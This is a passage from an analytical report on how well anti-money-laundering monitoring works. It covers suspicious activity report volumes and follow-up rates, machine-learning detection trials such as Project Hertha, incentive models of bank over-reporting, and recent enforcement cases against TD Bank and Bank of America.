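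According to Levi, a criminal who pays a launderer is buying money usable in the legal economy and some freedom from worry about confiscation. If monitoring makes laundering riskier, launderers should charge more. Their fees can also cost criminals far more than seizures do. If a launderer charges 10%, a trafficker who launders $100,000 loses $10,000 to the fee, while the average loss to seizure at UNODC's rate would be about $200.

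Monitoring would not account for all of that $10,000. Levi notes that Al Capone was laundering money before laundering was a crime, presumably to hide the link between his wealth and his offences. A more useful measure of monitoring's effect is therefore whether fees have risen as controls have tightened. Nazzari and Reuter's review contains no sign that they have, which counts against a strong deterrent effect, since the controls expanded greatly over the same decades.

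The evidence from laundering fees isn't conclusive, because good data on them are scarce. Sharman says Nazzari and Reuter accept that the poor evidence makes any verdict on the system tentative, whether favourable or not. Fees could also stay steady because two changes cancel out, such as stricter banks pushing them up and more competition among launderers pushing them down.

There is also a ceiling on how much a higher fee can deter. Haak (2025), in *To Launder or Not to Launder*, analyses this with a mathematical model in which criminals can use dirty money directly. A much simpler version shows the idea. Let *d* be what a dirty dollar is worth to a criminal who spends it as it is, and *c* the cost of laundering it. The criminal picks the better option and gets

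max(*d*, 1 − *c*)

Suppose a dirty dollar is worth *d* = 80 cents to a criminal who spends it without laundering it. If laundering costs 10 cents, the criminal launders the dollar and keeps 90 cents. If tighter controls raise the cost to 30 cents, the criminal spends the dollar dirty and gets 80 cents of value from it. Raising the cost to 50 cents makes no difference, because the criminal has already stopped laundering. Controls therefore can't take more than 1 − *d*, or 20 cents in this example. For a street dealer who mostly needs cash for rent and stock, *d* may be close to a full dollar, so controls probably have the most effect on people with more dirty money than they can easily spend.

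The best evidence that criminals respond to controls comes from studies of where they keep their money. Fracassi and colleagues cite a study of Colombia by Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams (2020), which found that criminal organisations deposited less in banks after enforcement increased. The banks then lent less to businesses unconnected to crime. Fracassi and colleagues also cite Morse (2019), which found that cross-border bank liabilities fell significantly for countries that FATF put on its public list of poor performers.

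These results show that enforcement can push money out of banks, but not what the criminals did next. They may have given up some of their business, or they may have switched to cash, property or a less careful bank. Smuggling across the Mexican border illustrates the switch to cash. UNODC cites an analysis of dollar notes returning from Mexican banks, which implied that smugglers had taken at least $17 billion a year in cash out of the United States in 2003 and 2004. Carrying banknotes over a border is slow and risky, and avoiding bank reports is a plausible reason to do it. But part of the cash was payment for drugs that had come from Mexico.

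Morse's result is even harder to interpret because a listing also discourages legitimate business. Foreign banks may cut ties with a whole country to avoid trouble, which would reduce that country's cross-border liabilities even if criminals had not changed their behavior.

If anti-money-laundering controls deter crime, there should be less crime where the controls are stronger. A simple comparison between countries is misleading, because rich countries tend to have both better controls and less crime. Fracassi and colleagues try to avoid this problem by using the timing of FATF's evaluations. FATF sets the order of assessments at the start of each round, mainly by when it last assessed each country, so the date has little to do with a country's current crime. Countries make more than 85% of their improvement in compliance during the three-year assessment period. The researchers could therefore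 compare countries that had just been evaluated with others that had not.

Over the four years after an evaluation, detected cases of money laundering rose by 31%. Drug trafficking, human trafficking, corruption and fraud did not change measurably. In legitimate business, trade with other countries fell by 3.7%, while foreign direct investment rose by 8.1%.

The 31% could mean that banks and police became better at finding launderers, or that prosecutors changed what they charged. Levi writes that the easiest way for a country to please FATF's evaluators is to prosecute more people for laundering the proceeds of their own crimes. A drug dealer who would once have faced only a drugs charge is then also counted as a launderer, even though nobody has discovered anything new.

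Fracassi and colleagues warn that the lack of change in other crimes does not prove that the controls fail. Official crime data are noisy, and four years may be too short for new laws to change behaviour. Better detection could also increase the share of crimes that are recorded while deterrence reduces the number committed, leaving the recorded total flat. Levi suggests that the amount of crime may stay the same but be spread among more criminals, because each finds it hard to store a great deal of money. Crime counts would not show that change, even if it prevented anyone from becoming very rich and powerful.

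Nobody can observe a world with the same criminals and no AML system, and without that comparison it is as hard to call the system a success as a failure. Sharman reports that critics of Nazzari and Reuter's paper raised the missing comparison at a conference in the Bahamas in January 2025. FATF's vice-president, Jeremy Weil, also replied there that the system was a work in progress and that the next round of evaluations would put more weight on effectiveness. Levi notes that FATF's evaluations have assumed the benefits of prevention without measuring them. Deterrence is a good reason not to treat 0.2% as the whole effect of monitoring, but the evidence so far gives little reason to think the rest of the effect is large.

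## What becomes of suspicious activity reports

A bank that reports the crane technician's $8,000 has met its legal obligation. Stopping him is then up to investigators, who have millions of other reports to choose from.

### How many reports there are

The number of SARs filed in the United States has risen every year since fiscal 2022, when FinCEN received 4.3 million. In fiscal 2025 it received 4.8 million, about 12% more. Currency transaction reports rose only about 4% over the same period, to 21.5 million.

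British and German institutions file fewer reports than American ones. The National Crime Agency, which includes the UK's FIU, gives a total of 866,616 for the year to March 2025 in its *SARs Annual Report Annexes*. Germany's FIU received 374,693 in 2025, according to PayTechLaw's summary, *FIU Annual Report 2025*. The table also shows reports per resident, using rounded populations of 340 million for the US, 69 million for the UK and 84 million for Germany.

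| Country and period | SARs | Per 1,000 residents | Share from banks and similar firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, fiscal 2025 | 4.8 million | 14 | about 53% |
| United Kingdom, year to March 2025 | 866,616 | 13 | about 86% |
| Germany, 2025 | 374,693 | 4.5 | about 85% |

The American share comes from Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), which counts 2.193 million reports from banks, savings associations and credit unions out of 4.105 million in calendar 2025. The 4.105 million is well below FinCEN's total for the fiscal year, so the share is more useful than either count. The British share includes electronic-money firms, which filed about 16% of all British reports.

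Reporting rates depend heavily on who has to report, so Germany's lower rate doesn't show that it has less crime or that its banks are less alert. German reports rose by 41% in a single year, which PayTechLaw attributes mainly to newly regulated firms and expanded business models. Online-only banks and similar firms filed 108,158 reports in 2025, up from 43,190 in 2022.

### How many reports lead to action

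The best-known studies of follow-up, the Bank Policy Institute's 2018 survey of large US banks and Europol's *From Suspicion to Action* (2017), both found that investigators follow up only a small minority of reports. Europol is publicly funded, but the Bank Policy Institute is a lobby group funded by large banks, which pay for monitoring and would like it to cost less. Its survey also probably missed some use of the reports, because it relied on what banks know about follow-up, and investigators can read reports in FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has studied how agencies use the reports and criticised the lack of data on outcomes.

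In 2025 the German FIU sent 67,024 analyses to other authorities, 24% fewer than the year before, even though it received many more reports. It attributed the drop to a decision to concentrate on riskier cases. It sent about 18 analyses for every 100 reports it received, but this isn't the share of reports used, because one analysis can combine many reports. In one case, a call-centre fraud that cost victims €8 million, the FIU found 110 relevant reports and used its analysis to identify another 35 people and 10 shell companies.

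German prosecutors also tell the FIU what became of the cases it sent them. Of the 41,743 notices they returned in 2025, 1,669 (4%) concerned an indictment, a judgment or another court decision. In the other 96%, prosecutors had dropped the case.

The 4% understates how often reports are used, because a prosecutor has to look at a case before dropping it, so dropped cases also count as used. The FIU also says its information often helps with investigations of the underlying crime, even when prosecutors drop the laundering case. That is plausible, but PayTechLaw points out that the FIU gives no solid data on how often it happens.

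In the UK, a bank that suspects a transaction involves criminal property can ask the FIU for consent before going ahead. Institutions made 57,666 such requests in the year to March 2025, about 7% of all their reports. Decisions took 2.8 days on average, and refusals covered a record £382.6 million, according to CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026). The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds* reports that the requests led to 2,048 measures against assets, such as account freezing orders. If each measure came from a different request, about 3.6% of requests led to one.

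A single request accounted for more than £103 million of the £382.6 million. Without it, the average per measure falls from about £187,000 to about £137,000. The British procedure takes much less time than the 79 days an American bank could take to report the technician, but it helps only if the bank is suspicious before carrying out the transaction.

Germany's FIU can also block suspicious transactions. It did so in 106 cases in 2025, 55 of them prompted by information from foreign authorities. The blocked transactions were worth €751.8 million, including €585 million in a single case. PayTechLaw describes the remaining sum of about €166 million as broadly in line with earlier years, but it is almost nine times the 2024 total of €18.8 million.

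A scheme can also continue despite many reports. In a German case called Operation Chargeback, fraudsters charged the credit cards of more than 4.3 million people in 193 countries, causing losses of over €300 million. They exploited payment companies, with help from insiders at four of them. Institutions had filed several hundred reports, yet the scheme ran for years. PayTechLaw criticises the FIU for not explaining why. *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), from the Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime, says that FIUs receive reports they cannot match across borders, which may explain why the scheme lasted so long.

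### How often a suspect has a report on file

US agencies usually defend the reports by citing the share of suspects in their investigations who had a report on file. This is the look-back rate, although here it covers suspects as well as convicted offenders.

The highest figures come from tax investigators, whose look-back rate in fiscal 2025 was nearly 80% for SARs and 66.8% for currency transaction reports, according to the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026). Their cases include money laundering and other non-tax crimes. Over fiscal 2023 to 2025, the share of cases with any report ranged from 63% for employment tax evasion to 99% for refund fraud.

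A currency transaction report means little by itself, because any busy restaurant that deposits its cash may have one. A SAR is more informative. From fiscal 2022 to 2025, institutions filed 18.4 million SARs. If each had named a different person, they would have covered about 7% of America's roughly 270 million adults. This comparison is rough, because some SARs name several people and many name someone already reported, but 80% is far above what chance would produce. Part of the gap may arise because tax investigators look at people who move a lot of money.

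About one in ten tax investigations began with a suspicious activity report (SAR). Overall, 11.7% of investigations began with a filing, and in 89.3% of those cases the filing was a SAR.

The FBI's figures are lower, and they separate types of crime. FinCEN gives the share of active investigations linked to a SAR or a currency transaction report in each of five programs:

| FBI program | Investigations linked to a report | Subjects named in SARs | SARs |
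|---|---|---|---|
| Drug enforcement task forces | 47.6% | 1,353 | 2,173 |
| Complex financial crime | 38.8% | 5,257 | 14,167 |
| Transnational organised crime (groups listed as terrorist) | 32.8% | 581 | 1,166 |
| Public corruption | 27.4% | 848 | 1,990 |
| International terrorism | 15.1% | 279 | 636 |

Of these categories, public corruption is the closest to bribing an infrastructure worker. Only 27.4% of the FBI's active corruption investigations had a linked report, even though the FBI already knew whom to look for. That figure includes cash reports, which don't reflect suspicion. The share is probably lower still among undiscovered offenders, as with any look-back rate. But the figures may count only reports from fiscal 2025, in which case including older reports would raise the share. This is a rough guide to how often corruption shows up in the reports, but it is much more relevant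 than the 1% of criminal money that authorities seize.

FinCEN also surveys the people who search its database, and about 1,400 responded in fiscal 2025. About 90% said the data helped them identify new leads, and 86% said they had used it to open a new investigation or examination. The survey shows that many investigators find the reports useful, but it doesn't measure how often a report helps. FinCEN warns that the response rate was below 80% and that it has not checked whether those who replied differ from those who didn't.

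The number of searches is similarly hard to interpret. Tax investigators searched the database more than 3.9 million times in fiscal 2025 and checked 94% of their cases against it, but the search count includes searches that found nothing.

### What FATF's evaluation adds

FATF's 2026 evaluation of the United States, which lists financial intelligence among the country's strengths, supports the agencies' view. Pycraft reports that the assessors, who visited in March (FATF 2026), called the American system "mature and highly capable". They found the country compliant or largely compliant with 30 of the 40 Recommendations.

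In the headline of its press release on the evaluation, the US Treasury said FATF had recognised the American system as effective. But Appel (2026), in *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals*, reported that the country is falling short. Both readings have some basis, because FATF gave the country two ratings of Low, its lowest mark, alongside the nine good ones.

FATF rated the United States Low for both transparency of ownership and supervision of businesses outside finance. Lawyers, accountants, estate agents and firms that set up companies remain outside the full AML rules. FATF put the country in "enhanced follow-up", its closer form of monitoring, which is separate from the grey list, and gave it three years to complete a list of actions.

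The rating for financial intelligence measures how well agencies obtain and use information. It doesn't measure what share of reports they use or how many illicit payments banks report. An agency could use financial intelligence well in every case it opened and still leave most of the reports in the database unread.

The weakness on ownership matters more for a bribe, because an investigator who finds the report on the crane technician will next want to know who is behind the company that paid him. State registries generally don't collect that information. FinCEN's register was meant to cover 32 million companies, and domestic companies had filed about 15 million ownership reports before the exemptions. After the exemptions, FATF's assessors expected only about 11,667 foreign companies a year to report, and FinCEN now plans to delete the information about Americans. The assessors accepted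 that authorities can identify owners in complex investigations, but police may not think an $8,000 consulting fee is worth one. The assessors also found that scattered information and slow access prevent authorities from identifying owners systematically.

### Why both sets of figures can be true

There are far more reports than known suspects, so the use rate can be tiny while the look-back rate is large.

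The FBI's figures show how much the share of SARs used can differ from the share of investigations linked to SARs. The SARs in the table add up to 20,132, or fewer if some appear under two programs. Even if FBI agents read all of them, these five programs would have used only about 0.4% of the 4.8 million SARs filed in fiscal 2025. Yet SARs were linked to between 15% and 48% of the programs' investigations.

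Higher look-back rates would barely change this. If every investigation in the five programs had a linked report, and the number of linked SARs grew in proportion, those SARs would still make up only about 1.2% of the year's total. Other agencies use other reports, so the use rate for the whole country is higher than the FBI's share. But as long as banks file millions of reports and agencies open only thousands of cases, most reports will probably not be linked to any investigation.

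A report can be correct even if nobody uses it. A bank may have identified a bribe that nobody had time to investigate, and its report would then count towards the detection rate and precision but not the use rate. The look-back rate doesn't show how many illicit payments banks notice either, because it leaves out everyone the police never found.

The reports seem to be most valuable in bulk, once an investigation is under way. In fiscal 2025, agencies nominated 37 successful prosecutions for FinCEN's annual awards. Investigators in these cases reviewed 16,172 reports from 1,414 institutions, an average of about 437 reports per case. The cases led to $1.1 billion in seizures and 96 convictions, or one conviction for about every 168 reports reviewed. These are the agencies' best cases, so they show the reports at their most useful.

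Finding new suspects by reading reports appears to produce less. The review teams that read filings in each federal district seized $385.4 million over fiscal 2023 to 2025, according to the IRS. Institutions filed about 14.1 million SARs in those three years, so the teams seized roughly $27 per SAR. This figure may leave out seizures by other agencies to which the teams pass leads.

The hard part of detecting a scheme to bribe workers is therefore the first discovery. If police catch one worker or identify the company that paid him, they can search for the company's name and may find reports on the other workers. Until then, a report on the technician has to stand out from millions of others.

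### Banks in the human-smuggling data

In August 2026 FinCEN published an analysis of 67,540 reports about suspected human smuggling from 2023 to 2025, covering nearly $5 billion. Banks and credit unions filed about 3% of the reports but accounted for about 61% of the dollars (PYMNTS, *Banks Find the Big Money in FinCEN’s $4.9 Billion Smuggling Data*, 2026), or roughly $3 billion (Pape, *Fincen data shows how banks spot human smuggling*, 2026). Money services businesses, such as companies that send cash abroad for customers, filed almost all the others.

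| Filer | Reports | Amount | Average per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks and credit unions | about 2,000 | about $3 billion | about $1.5 million |
| Money services businesses | about 65,500 | about $1.9 billion | about $29,000 |

Banks appear to do most of the monitoring when it is measured in dollars, but almost none when it is measured by the number of reports. The few large bank reports would therefore dominate an interception rate measured in dollars, while the many small reports would dominate a detection rate that counts payments.

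The technician's $8,000 is much closer in size to what money services businesses report, which is a reason to doubt that we can learn much about bribes from banks' large share of the dollars. But a few enormous cases could have raised the banks' average to $1.5 million even if most of their reports were for much smaller amounts, so the average doesn't show that banks overlook small payments.

The two kinds of business also notice different things. According to PYMNTS, money services businesses often noticed transfers along migration routes and senders who seemed to be splitting payments to avoid the reporting rules. Other warning signs in the data included senders and recipients with no verifiable relationship and unusual amounts of cash near the border. An unknown company paying a crane technician would fit the first of these, but that sign is more useful to someone who already has a particular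 crime in mind.

PYMNTS concludes that future monitoring may depend on combining these views. American law already lets financial institutions share information about suspected laundering, and more than 7,200 have registered to do so. In fiscal 2025, about 65,480 suspicious activity reports, or 1.4% of the total, mentioned such sharing.

None of this gives a detection rate for smuggling, because some of the reported suspicions will be mistaken and nobody knows how many smuggling payments went unreported. GRC Report's *FinCEN Says Financial Institutions Flagged Nearly $5 Billion* adds that the number of reports fell by 62% in 2025 after a peak in 2024. Smuggling may have declined, smugglers may have changed how they take payment, or institutions may have paid less attention.

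### The 2026 proposals to direct effort by risk

If investigators use few reports, one remedy is to have banks spend less effort on lower-risk customers. FinCEN and three federal regulators proposed rules to do this in April 2026, and the Federal Reserve proposed matching rules for the banks it supervises on 7 July. Banks would have to build FinCEN's priorities into their risk assessments and concentrate resources on higher-risk customers and activities. In return, according to Morrison Foerster, the Federal Reserve would focus its supervision on "significant or systemic" failures rather than isolated or technical ones. The rules were still proposals when the firm described them on 26 October 2026.

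*Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) reports that the plan has started an argument over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker. The low use rates support the view that it would be smarter. If nobody will read most reports, analysts could spend some of the time they take on harder cases, but a bank that fears a penalty for every small lapse has little reason to let them.

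The look-back figures support the second view. A report may become useful only years later, when its subject comes under investigation, and the bank can't know in advance which reports those will be. The IRS makes a similar argument for keeping the $10,000 threshold for cash reports. In fiscal 2025, 46% of its new investigations had a main subject with a cash report below $20,000. The IRS might still have opened those investigations under a higher threshold, since many of the same people also had a SAR.

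Germany offers an early hint about the effects of focusing on risk, although there the FIU became more selective rather than the banks. The FIU sent out 24% fewer analyses in 2025, while the number of notices from prosecutors barely changed, falling from 41,821 to 41,743. Many of those notices probably concern older cases, so it is too early to tell whether the change has improved the intelligence or only reduced the amount.

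The proposals would probably weaken ordinary bank monitoring of bribed workers slightly. A crane technician with a steady wage looks like a low-risk customer, and a bank that missed one $8,000 payment to him could call it an isolated failure. The proposals could instead strengthen monitoring if FinCEN or the bank treated payments to port workers as a particular risk, because the bank would then have a reason to examine an account it would otherwise leave alone.

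## Why monitoring finds so little, and what better tools have changed

Even a bank with a good reason to examine the crane technician's account would struggle to tell his $8,000 from the innocent payments around it. Some of the difficulty is arithmetic and would remain even if the bank did everything right. The rest comes from what banks can see, what they learn afterwards, which mistakes regulators punish and how much banks spend on monitoring.

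### Rare crimes and false alarms

Illicit payments are such a small share of all payments that even accurate software mostly flags innocent ones. Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, gives the size of the effect. In words, the chance that a flagged payment is illicit equals the number of flagged illicit payments divided by the number of all flagged payments. In symbols,

P(illicit | flag) = *bd* ÷ [*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*]

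Here *b* is the base rate, *d* is the detection rate, and *f* is the false-positive rate, the share of innocent payments that the software flags. The result is the precision of the alerts.

In a hypothetical country, banks handle 100 million payments, of which 1,000 are illicit. Their software flags 80% of the illicit payments and 0.1% of the innocent ones. That produces 800 correct alerts and about 100,000 false ones, so 0.8% of the alerts are correct. If each alert takes an analyst an hour, as *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* assumes, checking them all would take one person more than 50 years.

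Catching more illicit payments barely improves precision. Even if the software flagged all 1,000, only 1% of its alerts would be right. Reducing false alarms helps much more, because they make up nearly all the alerts. If the software flagged 0.01% of innocent payments instead of 0.1%, precision would rise to 7.4%. For half of the alerts to be right, it could flag only one innocent payment in 125,000.

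An analyst's review works as a second test. If analysts report 80% of the correct alerts and 5% of the wrong ones, the banks file 640 correct reports and about 5,000 wrong ones, a precision of 11%. A report therefore deserves far more attention than an alert, but the review also lowers the share of illicit payments caught from 80% to 64%.

Banks have tried to reduce false alarms with machine learning. Instead of applying fixed rules, a model learns from past cases which combinations of features suggest crime, and gives each account or payment a risk score. Project Hertha, published in June 2025 by the Bank for International Settlements (a bank for central banks) and the Bank of England, tested such models on a large scale. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems* describes the experiment.

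The researchers had no real data with every crime labelled, so they simulated a year of British retail payments, with 308 million transactions, 1.8 million accounts and eight banks. They planted 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types, such as many accounts paying into a single account or money moving in a circle. About 1% of the accounts and 0.04% of the transactions were illicit.

A model called XGBoost then scored the accounts and flagged the riskiest 1%. Using only their own data, the simulated banks found 44% of the illicit accounts. Since the model flagged about as many accounts as there were illicit ones, its precision was also about 44%. The BIS Innovation Hub cites reports that as many as 95% of alerts at real banks are wrong, which would be a precision of 5%. (The industry often calls this a "false-positive rate" of 95%, although it is a share of alerts and not of innocent customers.)

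The 44% precision depends heavily on how common illicit accounts are in the simulation. At that precision, the model must have flagged about 0.57% of the innocent accounts. If only one account in 10,000 were illicit, and the model caught the same share of illicit accounts and flagged the same share of innocent ones, precision would fall to 0.8%, the same as in the invented country.

Hertha doesn't measure how much machine learning improves on fixed rules, because even its baseline banks used XGBoost, a machine-learning method. The BIS Innovation Hub calls Hertha's results successful compared with Europol's estimate that authorities recover less than 2% of laundered money. But the difference between Hertha's 44% detection rate and Europol's 2% doesn't measure progress, because Europol's figure is for money recovered, not detected. The project's estimate that $3 trillion is laundered each year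 comes from Nasdaq Verafin, which sells monitoring software.

The software can be more precise if it flags fewer accounts. When a similar model used payment-system data to flag only the 500 riskiest accounts, 95% of its flags were right. When it flagged enough accounts to find 51% of the illicit ones, 27% of the flags were right. A bank with few analysts would sensibly choose to flag fewer accounts.

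One payment to the technician would probably not make that list. The simulated schemes had warning signs such as large cash deposits, money that moved on quickly, very large transactions and dealings with risky countries. The simulation also had no business accounts, so it could not include a company that pays a port worker a consulting fee. Even among the schemes it did include, combined scores ranged from about 1% for the hardest type to around 90% for the easiest.

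### Learning from suspicion instead of proof

Hertha's models were trained on perfect labels, since the researchers knew which accounts they had made illicit. Banks rarely find out which of their reports were right, because an investigation may take years and the police may want to keep it secret even from the bank that filed the report.

A bank can train a model on its own past reports, but the model then learns what made the bank's analysts suspicious. The invented bank with 1,000 illicit payments filed 500 reports, of which 100 were right. A model that reproduced those 500 reports would get a perfect score against the bank's records but miss 900 illicit payments, all of which its training data had marked as innocent. If analysts had never reported a certain kind of bribe, the model would learn not to flag it.

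A bank can avoid this by using a method that needs no labels and simply looks for unusual behaviour. Hertha tested one, called Isolation Forest, on the payment-system data:

| Types of scheme | Found by the model with labels | Found by the model without labels |
|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 48% | 8% |
| New | 31% | 5% |
| All | 39% | 6% |

Each model flagged 1% of accounts, so picking accounts at random would have found about 1% of the illicit ones. Flagging unusual behaviour did better than chance, but 92–95% of the flags were wrong. Many innocent people do unusual things with their money, and the method cannot distinguish a house sale from a laundering scheme if they are equally rare.

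The "new" schemes were three types that the researchers left out of the training data. Even on these, the model with labels found six times as many illicit accounts as the one without. That is encouraging for catching crimes with few precedents. However, the new schemes shared some warning signs with the old ones, such as large cash deposits and new accounts, and a payer who avoided those signs would be harder to find. UniTTab, a newer deep-learning model, raised the payment system's combined score on new schemes from 10% to only 23%.

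The BIS Innovation Hub recommends that banks report what they found in each flagged account, so that the model can be retrained on the outcomes. It also suggests getting information on past cases from the police. Hertha did not test whether real banks and police forces would supply this information. A bank may have no confirmed cases of bribes to port workers, and better software cannot make up for that.

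### Each bank sees only its own accounts

A launderer can send money through a chain of banks. Each bank sees a payment come in and another go out, and both may look ordinary. The operator of the payment system can see the whole chain but knows much less about the people involved. In Hertha, the operator had only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and a code for each of the two accounts. The banks also had their customers' details and could see payments made by other methods.

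The researchers compared what each side found alone with what the banks found when they added the payment system's risk scores to their own models:

| Types of scheme | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using both |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All | 44% | 39% | 49% |

Sharing raised the proportion of illicit accounts found, originally 44%, by five percentage points overall. The project's headline figure of 12% more accounts is the same gain in relative terms. The BIS Innovation Hub describes the improvement as material but small. The banks also had to learn when the payment system's scores were reliable. If they had trusted those scores blindly, they would have found fewer illicit accounts than with their own models.

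The extra data helped most with schemes that used many accounts at many banks. It helped much less with schemes that used few accounts and mixed cash with several kinds of transfer. A single bribe from a company to a worker involves two accounts and no chain, so sharing data would probably add little. It could help more if the payer first moved the company's money through several banks, or used different companies to pay the workers. If one company paid all 20 workers from one account, its bank could already see all the payments.

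Data sharing also faces legal limits, which Hertha did not cover. In 2020, five Dutch banks founded a joint company, Transaction Monitoring Netherlands, to search their combined payments for suspicious patterns. The banks decided to wind it down after the European Union's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation restricted this kind of sharing. Joint monitoring raises a privacy concern because it exposes the payments of millions of innocent people to find a few criminals. Hertha's design partly addresses this concern by using codes instead of names, but a bank still has to link a flagged code to a customer before it can investigate.

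The information sharing that American law already allows usually starts when one bank suspects somebody, so it helps little with a chain of payments that looks ordinary at every bank.

### Fines that lead banks to report too much

Regulators punish banks for missing suspicious payments but not for reporting innocent ones. In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, Takáts (2006) modeled mathematically how this affects their reports. The title refers to the boy who raised so many false alarms that nobody came when there was a real wolf.

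In the model, a bank can pay to monitor a payment, which gives it an imperfect signal of whether the payment is laundering. The bank then decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. The government sees whether the bank filed a report but not how suspicious the bank was. It then chooses one probability of investigating payments with reports and another for payments without them. If it discovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

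This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the model. Of 1,000 payments, 100 are laundering, and the bank's signal is right 80% of the time. The bank therefore finds 260 payments suspicious, 80 of which are laundering. The other 740 look innocent, but 20 of them are laundering too. Monitoring costs $50 per payment, a report costs $100, and the government investigates 5% of the payments the bank does not report.

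Monitoring saves the bank money only if the fine for each unreported laundering payment the government discovers is more than $19,000. Monitoring every payment costs $50,000, and reporting the 260 suspicious ones costs another $26,000. In return, the bank avoids fines on the 80 laundering payments it reports, of which the government would have discovered 5%, or four.

Too large a fine also causes trouble, because it leads the bank to report payments it believes are innocent. Reporting the other 740 payments would cost the bank another $74,000 and protect it from a fine on the remaining 20 laundering payments, of which the government would discover one on average. If the fine is above $74,000, the bank therefore saves money by reporting every payment.

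With a moderate fine, the government concentrates on the 260 reported payments and investigates 57% of them, along with 5% of the others. Those 185 investigations uncover about 47 of the 100 laundering payments. With too large a fine, the government gets 1,000 identical-looking reports and learns nothing from them. In the model it still makes 185 investigations, but it has to choose them at random, as it would with no reports, and it uncovers only 18 or 19 of the laundering payments.

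As fines increase, prosecutions first rise and then fall. Takáts calls this an "Information Laffer curve", after the Laffer curve in economics, which shows tax revenue rising and then falling as the tax rate goes up.

Oddly, this means fines should be smaller for more harmful crimes. The government investigates such crimes more often, so a bank that fails to report one is already more likely to be fined. If the government investigated 6% of unreported payments instead of 5%, the bank would start reporting everything once the fine reached about $62,000 instead of $74,000. Takáts therefore considers the higher fines under the USA PATRIOT Act an understandable mistake.

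Another remedy, based on the model, is to charge banks a fee for each report. With a $100 fee, the invented bank would monitor properly at any fine above $25,500 and would report everything only if the fine exceeded $148,000. This gives regulators a much wider range of workable fines. The government could return the money to the banks as a group, since the fees are meant to discourage careless reports, not to raise revenue.

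American data from the years around 2000 fit the model. Fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. But money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN complained that institutions were filing reports whether or not the conduct was suspicious.

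This is only modest support for the theory. It comes from a few years in one country, and prosecutions depend on budgets and priorities as well as on reports. The argument also assumes that the amount of laundering stayed the same, which nobody can measure well.

Evidence from Italy suggests, by contrast, that more pressure can improve reporting. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after inspections with uninspected banks. The inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities then took action. The increase included higher-quality reports, whereas banks that were just protecting themselves should have added only low-quality ones. The two findings are compatible if Italian banks had been reporting too little, because on Takáts's curve more pressure improves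 reporting up to a point.

The model also assumes that the government uses reports only to decide whom to investigate. For that purpose, each extra report makes the others less useful. But a million unrelated reports barely hinder an investigator who searches the database for a known name. Over-reporting therefore mainly makes it harder to discover a scheme in the first place.

### Banks that did not look

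Better models and incentives make no difference to payments that a bank's software never examines. In 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to launder money. According to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.*, the bank did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, from January 2018 to April 2024. It had deliberately excluded most cheques and all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house (ACH), the system that carries most American wages and bill payments.

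If the crane technician had banked at TD and the company had paid him through ACH, the automated system would not have examined the $8,000. Even a very good model cannot compensate for a gap this large. If TD had found 44% of the illicit money in the transactions it monitored, and criminals had used all types of transaction equally, it would have found about 3.5% of the illicit money overall.

The main reason monitoring found so little was cost. The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* describes a monitoring program that hardly changed from 2014 to 2022, while managers postponed or cancelled improvements under what the bank called a "flat cost paradigm". Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank accounts between 2019 and 2023. The bank's penalties came to $1.8 billion.

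One network moved more than $470 million through accounts in other people's names and bribed bank employees with over $57,000 in gift cards to overlook this, according to Morristown Minute's *TD Bank Faces $1.8 Billion in Penalties for Bank Secrecy Act*. The case is a warning for anyone who relies on financial monitoring to catch bribery, because the people who were supposed to notice suspicious payments took bribes themselves, in a form that a bank transfer rule could not detect.

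In October 2026, the Treasury announced penalties of $1.21 billion against Bank of America, the second-largest bank in the United States. Regulators found that it had failed to properly monitor trillions of dollars in transactions and had reported more than $5 billion of suspicious activity late or not at all (Brown, 2026, *Bank of America hit with $1.2 billion penalty over money laundering allegations*). More than $1 billion of that activity involved national security and other priority risks, such as Chinese laundering networks.

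FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) covers conduct from January 2018 to July 2025. Bank of America admitted that it broke the law "willfully", which in this area of law includes reckless disregard, so the admission does not mean that managers intended to help criminals. The bank replied that it had invested billions of dollars in technology and assigned thousands of employees to fighting financial crime, and that its team was "far along with" addressing the regulators' concerns.

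The Treasury also found that the bank relied too much on inquiries from the police and other financial institutions to identify suspicious customers, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Bank of America fined US$1.2 billion by U.S. government* (2026). When a bank files a report after such an inquiry, its look-back rate rises even though it discovered nothing itself, which may partly explain why American look-back rates are high.

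Neither bank behaved as one would expect from the crying-wolf argument. In Takáts's model, a bank saves money by not monitoring only when the expected fine is too small. But a bank can report too much and monitor too little at the same time. Fear of a penalty may lead its analysts to report nearly everything the software flags, while its budget keeps the software from checking most payments. Lower fines would then reduce the useless reports but make the lack of monitoring worse.

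Regulators usually order improvements and impose a penalty if they do not happen. The results have been mixed at best. Bank of America was ordered to fix its program in December 2024, but significant problems persisted. FinCEN imposed a $125 million penalty on a broker-dealer that failed to fix the monitoring faults behind an earlier order. The law firm Troutman reports that this failure left more than 50,000 foreign currency wires, worth over $10 billion, unmonitored.

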